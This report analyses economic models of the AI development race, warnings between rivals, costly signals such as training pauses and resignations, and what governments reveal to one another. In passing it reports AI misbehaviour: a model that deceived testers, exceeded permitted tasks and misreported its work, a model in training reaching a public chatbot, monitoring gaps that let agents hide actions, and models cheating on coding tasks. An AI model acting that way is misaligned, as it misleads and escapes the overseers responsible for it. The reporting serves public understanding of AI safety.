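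According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. Even a poor check can be enough to make the listener act on the warning. Suppose the listener whose belief stopped at 43% has its own test, which is right only 60% of the time. If the test also raises an alarm, the listener's belief rises to 53% and it delays its model. If the test is clean, its belief falls to 33%. A sender that expects such a check also has less to gain from a false warning.

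The developers best able to check a warning are probably those with similar models, which makes them the sender's closest competitors. They have the most to lose by believing a false warning. A developer far behind has less to lose by waiting, but may not have a model capable enough to show the danger.

The paper also uses the model to assess how well current early-warning systems resist manipulation. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case for AI scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

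### Racing when both sides know the risk

Developers may keep racing even if they agree about the danger. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that know the risk exactly and send each other no messages. The paper appeared in September 2026, shortly after Amodei called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported him, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

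In the model, each developer chooses its speed at every moment, from a full pause to top speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace below that top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced developer's progress stays within what safety research allows. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would end both developers' profits for good. Each developer's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's.

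The following invented numbers satisfy the paper's assumptions. Racing adds 30 percentage points a year to a developer's profit growth, and a rival's racing subtracts 20. Safety research moves at half the top speed, and developers discount future profits by 15% a year. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year until a disaster occurs. If both keep pace with safety research, which the paper calls pacing, their profits grow by 5% a year without any risk.

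Pacing forever is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10 years of current profit. If racing brings a constant yearly risk *h*, racing forever is worth

1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + *h*) = 1 / (0.05 + *h*)

The risk may instead grow as the developers get further ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh summarise such a risk with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing worth the same amount. If racing is worth eight years of profit, the effective hazard is 1/8 − 0.05, or 7.5% a year.

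What the developers do depends on where the effective hazard lies:

- Below 5%, racing is worth more than pacing, and permanent pacing cannot last.
- Between 5% and 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The developers prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down if the other will always race.
- Above 15%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit is the 5 points a year of extra profit growth that the two developers get by racing together instead of pacing. The upper limit is the 15 points a year of growth that a developer gives up by halving its speed while its rival races. Faster safety research lowers both limits because developers then give up less growth by pacing.

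In the middle range, two companies could either race or show restraint, depending on what each expects of the other. A believable warning that raised both developers' estimate of the yearly risk from 4% to 10% would make restraint possible but not certain. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as a cost of disaster, but they note that developers who also cared about harm to other people would find restraint easier to sustain.

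### What rivals cannot see

A developer can respond to a rival's racing only if it notices it. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed in September that an unreleased model, more powerful than its flagship GPT-6 Astra, had produced a proof of one of mathematics' best-known open problems. Before this announcement, competitors may not have known how far ahead OpenAI was.

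In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that a developer sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. Pacing can then depend on a threat, with each developer pacing as long as the other appears to and racing forever once it detects cheating. With a longer lag, a cheating developer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

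Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last. With the same invented numbers and a constant yearly risk, it implies:

| Yearly risk while racing | Value of racing together, in years of profit | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.1 | none |
| 5.5% | 9.5 | 6 months |
| 6% | 9.1 | 1 year |
| 8% | 7.7 | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 6.7 | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | 5.0 or less | any |

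At a risk of 5.5%, a developer that can hide its work for a year can expect to earn the equivalent of about 10.5 years of current profit by cheating, compared with 10 by pacing. If outsiders working inside the company could shorten that year to three months, cheating would no longer be more profitable. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators.

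A developer's own claim to be pacing would not shorten the lag. A cheat would make the same claim as an honest developer, so listeners would ignore it.

More visibility does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, published in July, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a developer cannot restart after stopping and that its rival notices the stop only after a random delay. The first to stop loses ground during the delay and still faces the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is long enough, both developers may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

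The paper then adds doubt about whether the rival would ever be willing to stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two developers that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, the developers may stop immediately or race to disaster. Axios reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", a position close to the lowest level of trust.

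At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse. A developer that will soon know whether its rival has stopped can wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. A developer can stop first without losing much only when detection is fast enough. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, draws the lesson "trust, but verify" from the paper, though he also quotes this warning about transparency. Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, one of the companies in the race.

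The two papers differ partly because developers in the September model can punish a rival they see cheating by starting to race again, which discourages cheating. A developer that has stopped for good cannot make this threat.

### Publishing every finding at once

Gan considers a more drastic kind of openness, in which developers immediately publish all their findings about how to make AI more capable. His model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

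In the main version, three developers race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same pace for all three and maximised their joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

Each developer races because it bears only a third of the risk its own speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, before a developer accepts it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough, but a racing developer requires 8.3 points, of which 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

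If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would take all the added risk into account. In the model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to.

Gan says real releases fall short of this ideal because developers publish late, keep some research private, and let foreign rivals read what they publish. Publishing late or keeping research private lets a developer retain part of its advantage. By his figures, holding back findings for two months would multiply a developer's odds against each rival by about 1.16. A developer that published everything would therefore have to trust its competitors to do the same, and publication was supposed to remove the need for that trust.

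Restraint by one developer alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three slowed to the pace set by the common rule, the other two would cut the share of their computing power used for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a common rule would bring.

Gan takes the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and treats it as the top of a range. If the figure is 25% instead, a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4%, but the contest accounts for less of the gap. The model also cannot reproduce the assumed speed of racing if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. His results are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

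### Why a disaster might not slow the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers would keep racing after a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot". Many people expect such a disaster to persuade developers to slow down, because the evidence of danger would no longer depend on anyone's word.

Tan models two rivals, each deciding whether to be the first to deploy AGI. If it works safely, the first to deploy takes the whole prize. If it goes wrong, both suffer equally. Suppose the prize is worth *V*, deployment costs 7, the chance of disaster is 30%, and a disaster would cost each rival 100:

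payoff from deploying first = 0.7*V* − 0.3 × 100 − 7

payoff from letting the rival deploy = −0.3 × 100

The expected loss from disaster is 30 in both lines, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better whenever 0.7*V* is more than 7, which means the prize is worth more than 10. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than about 53. If the prize is 40, a rival expects to lose 9 if it deploys and 30 otherwise, so it deploys. Tan calls the range between 10 and 53 the "suicide region".

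If the harm from a disaster is 200 instead of 100, the lower limit of the suicide region stays at 10 and the upper limit rises to about 96. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without deterring anyone.

A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has an even stronger motive to deploy first. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 70% and its rival's at 60%. With a disaster cost of 50, it will deploy for any prize above about 3. A more severe warning makes it hurry, because if the disaster cost rises to 100, it will deploy even for a prize worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

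The cancellation applies to the size of a disaster but not to its probability. If a warning shot convinced both rivals that the chance of disaster was 79% instead of 30%, the lower limit would rise from 10 to about 33. A developer competing for a prize of 20 would then hold back, while one competing for a prize of 40 would still deploy. Whether a warning shot slows the race depends partly on whether developers learn from it about the probability of a disaster or only about its size. A warning shot could also prompt governments to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe system.

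Tan's result also depends on the rival deploying if the developer doesn't. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth 0, and no developer would deploy for a prize below 53. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025 by modelling the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

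People may also disagree about what a warning shot means. *Will there be warning shots?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the danger of superintelligence, says that warning shots are unlikely to be clear. It compares AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad from an unknown poison and do not realise that it is mercury. It adds that plenty of warning signs have already appeared, including AI models that cheated on coding problems and pretended to share their developers' aims.

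The security incidents of summer 2026 give only weak evidence on the question. Several company leaders backed slower development that September, possibly because the incidents had changed their minds, but they could voice support without slowing down. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system meant to speed up AI research. Developers could have behaved this way whether they were caught in Tan's race or were waiting for one another in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

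### Where the models disagree

The table compares what each model assumes and concludes.

| Model | What a rival cannot see | Whether a developer can mislead with a warning | Effect of greater danger | Effect of letting rivals see more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Evidence of danger | Yes, by showing only the most alarming evidence | Developers may still not act | Warnings become more credible |
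| Racing and pacing | Models not yet deployed | No | Restraint is easier | Restraint is easier |
| Delayed detection | Whether the rival has stopped or ever would | No | Developers stop sooner | Usually helps, but can backfire at intermediate trust |
| Published findings | Nothing, once developers publish everything | No | Slowing down removes more risk | Removes the reason to race |
| Suicide region | Nothing, in the main version | No | A larger disaster deters nobody, but a likelier one can | Calms the early race, but may cause a sprint at the end |

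Only the early-warning model includes misreporting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer can hide that it is racing, but both sides already agree about the risk, so there is no belief to misstate. The other models therefore show that a warning can fail even if everyone believes it.

The papers disagree most clearly about whether greater danger slows developers down. Fudenberg and Koh say it does, because a developer that holds back can avoid or at least postpone the disaster. Tan says a larger disaster makes no difference, because the rival will cause it anyway. Which model fits better depends on whether rivals respond to restraint. Such a response is more plausible among a few companies that watch one another over several years than between two rivals who are each days from deploying AGI.

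The models also differ on the effects of openness. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race as long as both sides know that neither can deploy AGI soon, but near the end, a developer that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a developer that sees its rival pull ahead retaliates over many years, and the prospect of retaliation keeps both sides honest. In Tan's model, the race ends with the first deployment, so there is no time to retaliate.

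These differences affect how far a developer should believe its rival's warnings. In Tan's race, a rival would still deploy even if it believed an exaggerated warning about the size of a disaster, so a developer has no reason to exaggerate to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that raised its estimate of the yearly risk from 4% to 10% might stop racing, so a developer could make up the higher figure and then secretly pull ahead. Rivals therefore have the most reason to doubt a warning when believing it would change what they do.

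## Costly actions as evidence of what companies and employees believe

A developer that delays a profitable model loses money, so rivals and officials may take the delay more seriously than a warning. They are right to do so if the delay meets a condition that the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. He explained why employers would pay graduates more even if a degree taught them nothing useful for the job. Studying is harder for less able people, so if a degree is hard enough that only able people find it worth the effort, employers can infer ability from it. Similarly, an action reveals a belief if it is worthwhile for people who hold the belief but not for people who lack it. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

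### A four-week delay

Suppose a company can release a model now or spend four more weeks testing it, and the delay would cost $4 billion in lost sales. (The figures are invented.) A worried company thinks the tests might prevent a disaster and values the avoided risk at $2 billion. An unworried company values it at nothing. Either company would gain $3 billion if customers and regulators believed it was worried, because they would trust it more.

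worried company's gain from delaying = 2 + 3 − 4 = $1 billion

unworried company's gain from delaying = 3 − 4 = −$1 billion

Suppose a delay costs a worried company $2 billion and an unworried company $4 billion. If being believed is worth between $2 billion and $4 billion, only the worried company gains by delaying, so the delay reveals its belief. If being believed is worth $5 billion, the worried company gains $3 billion by delaying and the unworried one gains $1 billion, so both delay and the delay reveals nothing. If being believed is worth less than $2 billion, neither delays.

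The $5 billion case assumes that a company that delays gets the full benefit, but observers who know that unworried companies also delay will not be fully convinced that the company is worried. Suppose the benefit is instead $5 billion multiplied by the probability observers give to the company being worried. An unworried company then breaks even by delaying when that probability is 80%. If half of all companies are worried, then in equilibrium all the worried companies delay and so do a quarter of the unworried ones. A delay then raises observers' estimate from 50% to 80%. If observers already thought at least 80% of companies were worried, every company would delay and their estimate would not change.

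A worried company could still set itself apart by waiting longer. At $1 billion a week, a six-week delay costs $6 billion, which is more than the $5 billion an unworried company could gain but less than the $7 billion a worried one could. The more a reputation for caution is worth, the longer a company has to pause to show that it is worried.

Even a delay that only the worried company would choose is just a rough measure of what that company believes. If being believed is worth $3 billion, the delay shows that the company values the avoided risk at at least $1 billion. Testing could be worth $1 billion because it cuts the chance of a catastrophe costing the company $100 billion by one percentage point, or because it cuts the chance of a $10 billion lawsuit by ten points. Observers cannot tell from the delay which one the company fears. If the model needed four more weeks of ordinary engineering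 anyway, the delay costs nothing and any company would announce it.

### Four kinds of cost

Scholars of international relations study how governments make threats and promises believable. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways to do this, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs and reducible costs. A brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI, and the examples in the table are based on that brief.

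| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does afterwards | Building facilities for testing AI systems |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does in the meantime | Continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible | At once, but later actions can win some of it back | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

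In Quek's experiments, each kind of cost made senders more credible when it was high, but reducible costs also worked when they were low. Receivers may still doubt a costly signal, though. In the earlier experiments in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) found that senders randomly assigned a strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, but that receivers backed down less than the senders expected.

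A refundable deposit is one example of a reducible cost. Suppose a company promises to run safety tests that will cost it $4 billion, and pays a $6 billion deposit that it gets back only if an auditor confirms it ran the tests. Even a company that isn't worried about the risks will run them, because losing the deposit would cost more than the tests. Officials can therefore rely on the promise, but the deposit isn't evidence of what the company believes.

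Sunk costs can be misleading signals if a pretender gains more from being believed than an honest sender does. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes this argument about states that promise not to abuse powerful AI, and it applies to companies too. Suppose being believed is worth $3 billion to a worried company and $6 billion to an unworried one, which plans to take risks once regulators stop watching it. A delay costing $5.5 billion would be worthwhile only for the unworried company, so an observer who took the delay as a sign of worry would mistake that company for a worried one. The paper also warns that a sender's aims can change after it has paid. A company may get a new chief executive, or new shareholders who want faster growth.

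### Signals that are hard to fake

Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signalling" for any way AI developers can show that their technology and methods are good for society. These signals need not be deliberate, since customers, staff and regulators can draw conclusions from anything they see a company do or fail to do. A statement of ethical principles may honestly express the intentions of the employees who wrote it and still be useless for predicting what the company will do.

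Nobody can observe intentions directly, so Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to send unless they are true. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle cannot easily copy it. Bright colours are a less reliable sign that a frog is poisonous, because harmless frogs can have them too. A signal that is easy to fake can still be credible if it is costly to send, as long as honest senders can bear the cost. Honest companies in a competitive industry may not be able to, because a precaution expensive enough to be convincing may also leave them unable to compete.

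Rosenstock describes a model, built with Cailin O'Connor, in which players who have let a partner down can apologise. Cooperation can survive if apologies are costly or hard to fake, the same players meet often enough, and some are willing to risk trusting an apology. A developer that halts its work after an accident is in a similar position to a player who apologises.

Signals also lose their meaning when people earn rewards for sending them. Rosenstock's example is a bounty on dead cobras in British colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. If governments rewarded announced pauses, developers would have a reason to schedule them during weeks when they needed to stop work anyway.

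### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. It announced the first pause on 18 August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted.

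The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

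OpenAI wrote in August that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays", but it didn't give a sum. It estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. This monitoring resembles an instalment cost, except that OpenAI could stop monitoring without outsiders noticing.

Outsiders could check only parts of this account. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. There is firmer evidence that OpenAI used the second pause to test its defences. Its tests uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers published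 a record of the flaw and released corrected versions.

OpenAI had also set a rule in August that staff were expected to halt an activity after a highest-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Mint reported that on 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. If the alert was highest-priority, the run continued for much longer than the rule allowed.

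OpenAI may have paused because it found its controls inadequate and thought it dangerous to continue. But a company with no fear of catastrophe would also have had good reason to pause, since a second break-in could have led to lawsuits and stricter regulation. Credibility is also unusually valuable after a scandal, which makes a pause more attractive to such a company. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to give up some research time to avoid another escape, but not how much harm it thought an escape might do.

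### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

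The delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers waited two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade than under the original plan, and could use the older GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

The public could see that OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra, but only OpenAI knew whether safety test results were the reason. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal pointed out that the article did not name them. A company could give the same explanation for a model that was late or disappointing.

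If the account is accurate, OpenAI gave up sales because it did not trust the model. The decision could reflect real concern about losing control of AI, but it could also be ordinary quality control, because businesses do not want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A company with no fear of catastrophe would also hold back such a model, so the decision does not meet Spence's condition for revealing that fear.

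OpenAI's next release supports the narrower interpretation. GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was also rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters, but it did not delay the release because of these abilities. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore better evidence that OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions than that it fears what obedient models could do.

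### Anthropic's dropped pledge and paused environments

Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

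A pledge of this kind binds a company only while breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose a pause would cost $4 billion and breaking the pledge would cost $3 billion in lost trust. A worried company that values the avoided risk at $2 billion keeps the pledge, because pausing avoids $5 billion in total losses. An unworried company breaks it, because it counts only the $3 billion in lost trust. If competition raises the cost of a pause to $6 billion, both companies break the pledge. A company that expects this can rewrite the policy first, which will probably damage its reputation less than breaking the pledge.

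Anyone can check this change by comparing the two versions of the policy. It hurts Anthropic by giving people less reason to believe its next promise. In Anthropic's defence, one developer that slows down alone may not achieve much. In Gan's model, a single developer's restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 57%. An honest company should also withdraw a pledge it no longer intends to keep, and a company that merely wanted to look cautious could have left the pledge in place until an occasion to pause arose. A critic could answer that Anthropic benefited from the pledge while it was easy to keep, and dropped it when it might have become hard to keep.

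The change is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is, because a company can believe the risk is very high and still refuse to pause alone. It is much better evidence of what Anthropic will do, and officials should not count on the company to pause while a competitor is close behind.

Later that year, on 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model learns by attempting tasks. The pause took up research time, but it did not deprive customers of a product they expected, and only people with access to Anthropic's systems could confirm that the environments were idle.

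A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations, so it had an obvious safety reason to stop similar work. It also had a commercial reason, because OpenAI had announced its own pause 13 days before, and a company known for caution would have looked bad doing less than its rival.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The commitments include controls to stop models from gaining unintended access to computer systems, an internal team to check that the controls work, and outside audits.

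Signing required very little of the companies, and refusing might have angered the president. Worried and unworried companies both had reason to sign, so the signatures do not show which companies were worried. The companies may have welcomed a first step towards outside checks that no law required, and may also have hoped that a voluntary document would prevent binding rules.

The commitments now have dates. The White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has met these deadlines, but they may not be able to tell whether its auditor is any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who will audit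 the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter standards for auditors.

OpenAI went further in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's offer to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

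One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

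Letting assessors in comes closer to meeting Spence's condition than signing the accord did, because a company that expects a bad report has more reason to fear a scandal than one that expects a good report. OpenAI's invitation is therefore some evidence that it expects its safeguards to hold up, but weaker evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is. The evidence would be stronger if there were no limits on what Apollo can publish.

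### Employees who gave up equity

Individual employees have also taken costly actions. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives", and probably gave up millions of dollars. Alexander cites both departures as evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger of AI for profit.

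Spence's condition fits these cases well, because the sacrifice is smaller for someone who holds the belief. An employee who thinks there is an 80% chance of a catastrophe before they can spend their $2 million expects to lose only $400,000 by giving it up, while a colleague with no such fear expects to lose the full $2 million. If leaving brings each of them $1 million worth of attention, new opportunities and peace of mind, only the worried employee leaves.

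Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is stronger evidence than his resignation. People leave jobs because of quarrels, exhaustion or better offers, but someone leaving for those reasons could have signed the promise and kept the shares. The strength of the signal depends on how much he expected to lose. If he thought there was only a 50% chance that OpenAI would take the shares, his expected loss was $1 million. The same loss is also a smaller sacrifice for someone already rich.

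He also gained a large audience and now leads an advocacy group. But he could not have been sure of either when he refused, so refusing would have been a risky way to start a career in campaigning. The simplest explanation is that he meant what he said. The evidence about Coxon is a little weaker, because Alexander calls the loss only likely and gives no exact figure.

People can sincerely believe things that are false, and some have given up homes and savings for prophecies that failed. An employee who gives up a lot to resign is probably not lying about their beliefs, but those beliefs may still be honestly mistaken or shaped by their motives.

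The weight a sincere resignation deserves as evidence of risk depends on what the employee knew. In the opening example, an honest warning raised the government's estimate from 30% to 79% because it rested on a test that was right nine times in ten. A resignation by an employee who has seen unpublished results of that quality may deserve similar weight. An employee who leaves after reading only public arguments adds an opinion but no new evidence. Several resignations by people who worked together and read the same essays may deserve little more weight than a single resignation.

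Resignations also reveal little about what the remaining employees believe. Suppose that 200 of a company's 4,000 employees think a catastrophe is likely, and ten of them leave publicly. The public would see the same ten departures whether the other 3,800 employees were moderately worried or not worried at all. In either case, employees earn a salary by staying, and some worried employees also stay because they hope to make the technology safer. An unworried employee has no equally costly way to prove their sincerity, so this kind of evidence comes almost entirely from people who are alarmed.

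## What governments tell one another about AI

Resignations and pauses are informative because outsiders can see what someone gave up. Governments know less about one another because they keep much of their AI work secret and cannot freely inspect each other's laboratories. No court punishes one state for misleading another, and a state may misstate how capable its AI is, how dangerous it believes AI to be, or what it intends to do with a lead.

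### Boasts and calls for caution

A boast can persuade a rival to give up or to try harder. In an invented example, two countries compete for an AI system worth 100 to whoever builds it first, and one of them can spend 20 on a crash programme. If the two are level, the programme raises that country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth 30. If the country is far behind, its chance rises only from 5% to 15%, which is worth 10, and if it is far ahead, from 90% to 95%, which is worth 5. It will therefore pay for the programme only if it thinks the race is close.

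A rival that is level therefore gains by pretending to be far ahead. A rival that is far behind loses by pretending to be level, but it may do so anyway to impress its own citizens or its allies, and so start a race it is likely to lose. Claims to be far ahead also stop working when too many of them are false. If half of the rivals that make this claim are really level, the crash programme is worth 20 on average, which equals its cost. If more than half are bluffing, the claim deters nobody because the programme is worth more than it costs.

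A government that calls for caution meets the same suspicion as a developer that warns a competitor, because it would gain if only the other side slowed down. A country that is ahead could propose a pause to preserve its lead, and a country that is behind could urge its rival to slow down temporarily so that it can catch up. A government that is behind may also hide real worry, because admitting that AI is dangerous strengthens the case for a pause that would keep it behind. A call for caution is easier to believe if the government making it offers to slow down too and let the other side inspect, since a government that planned to keep racing would risk exposure.

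### When openness makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that a disaster can become either less or more likely when each country knows exactly what the other can do.

In one model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a level of research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − *η*, where *η* ("enmity") is how much the state minds losing to the rival.

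state's expected payoff = own safety × chance of winning + (1 − *η*) × rival's safety × chance of losing

Luck also matters. A number *m*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, sets how much a lead in performance counts:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead))

A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 73% if *m* is 10. If *m* is extremely high, the better performer always wins.

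The model has three information conditions. Under public information, each state knows both states' capabilities. Under private information, it knows only its own. Under no information, it knows neither, as might happen when nobody can tell whether a line of research will work.

The effect of openness is easiest to see when the better performer always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety is the gap between the two states' capabilities divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, its rival would do better to cut corners and overtake it. If capabilities are private, a state's safety is its own capability divided by 1 + *η*, again up to 1. A capable state thinks it is probably ahead, so it can be careful.

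The table applies these formulas with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 47% | 44% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 47% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 30% | 38% |

Openness makes a race between unequal states safer, because the leader learns that it has time to be careful, but it makes a race between near equals much more dangerous, because both learn that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the outcome. With these numbers, openness increases the danger on average.

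Public information about capabilities can become safer than private information when luck plays a larger part, which the model represents with a lower *m*. If two states know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety of 2 / (*mη*) in the model. With enmity (*η*) at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 78% when *m* is 10, 56% when *m* is 5, and zero once *m* falls to about 2.2. States that know only their own capability change their safety less as *m* falls, because they cannot tell whether the race is close. In a simulation with the same enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information when *m* was above 6 and safer when it was below. When *m* is 6, a capability lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

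The risk is never higher when states don't know their own capabilities than when each knows only its own, because a state that cannot tell where it stands has less reason to gamble. Risk rises in all three conditions if the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing its own version before the race is over. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but controls only part of the danger.

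Small leads tend to matter more as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb required and put speed and secrecy first. By this reasoning, countries should be open about AI early in its development and more careful about what they reveal later. Claims about the pace of AI can also do harm in themselves. An official who says that victory is near and certain encourages other governments to believe that every small lead counts, making them less willing to spend time on safety.

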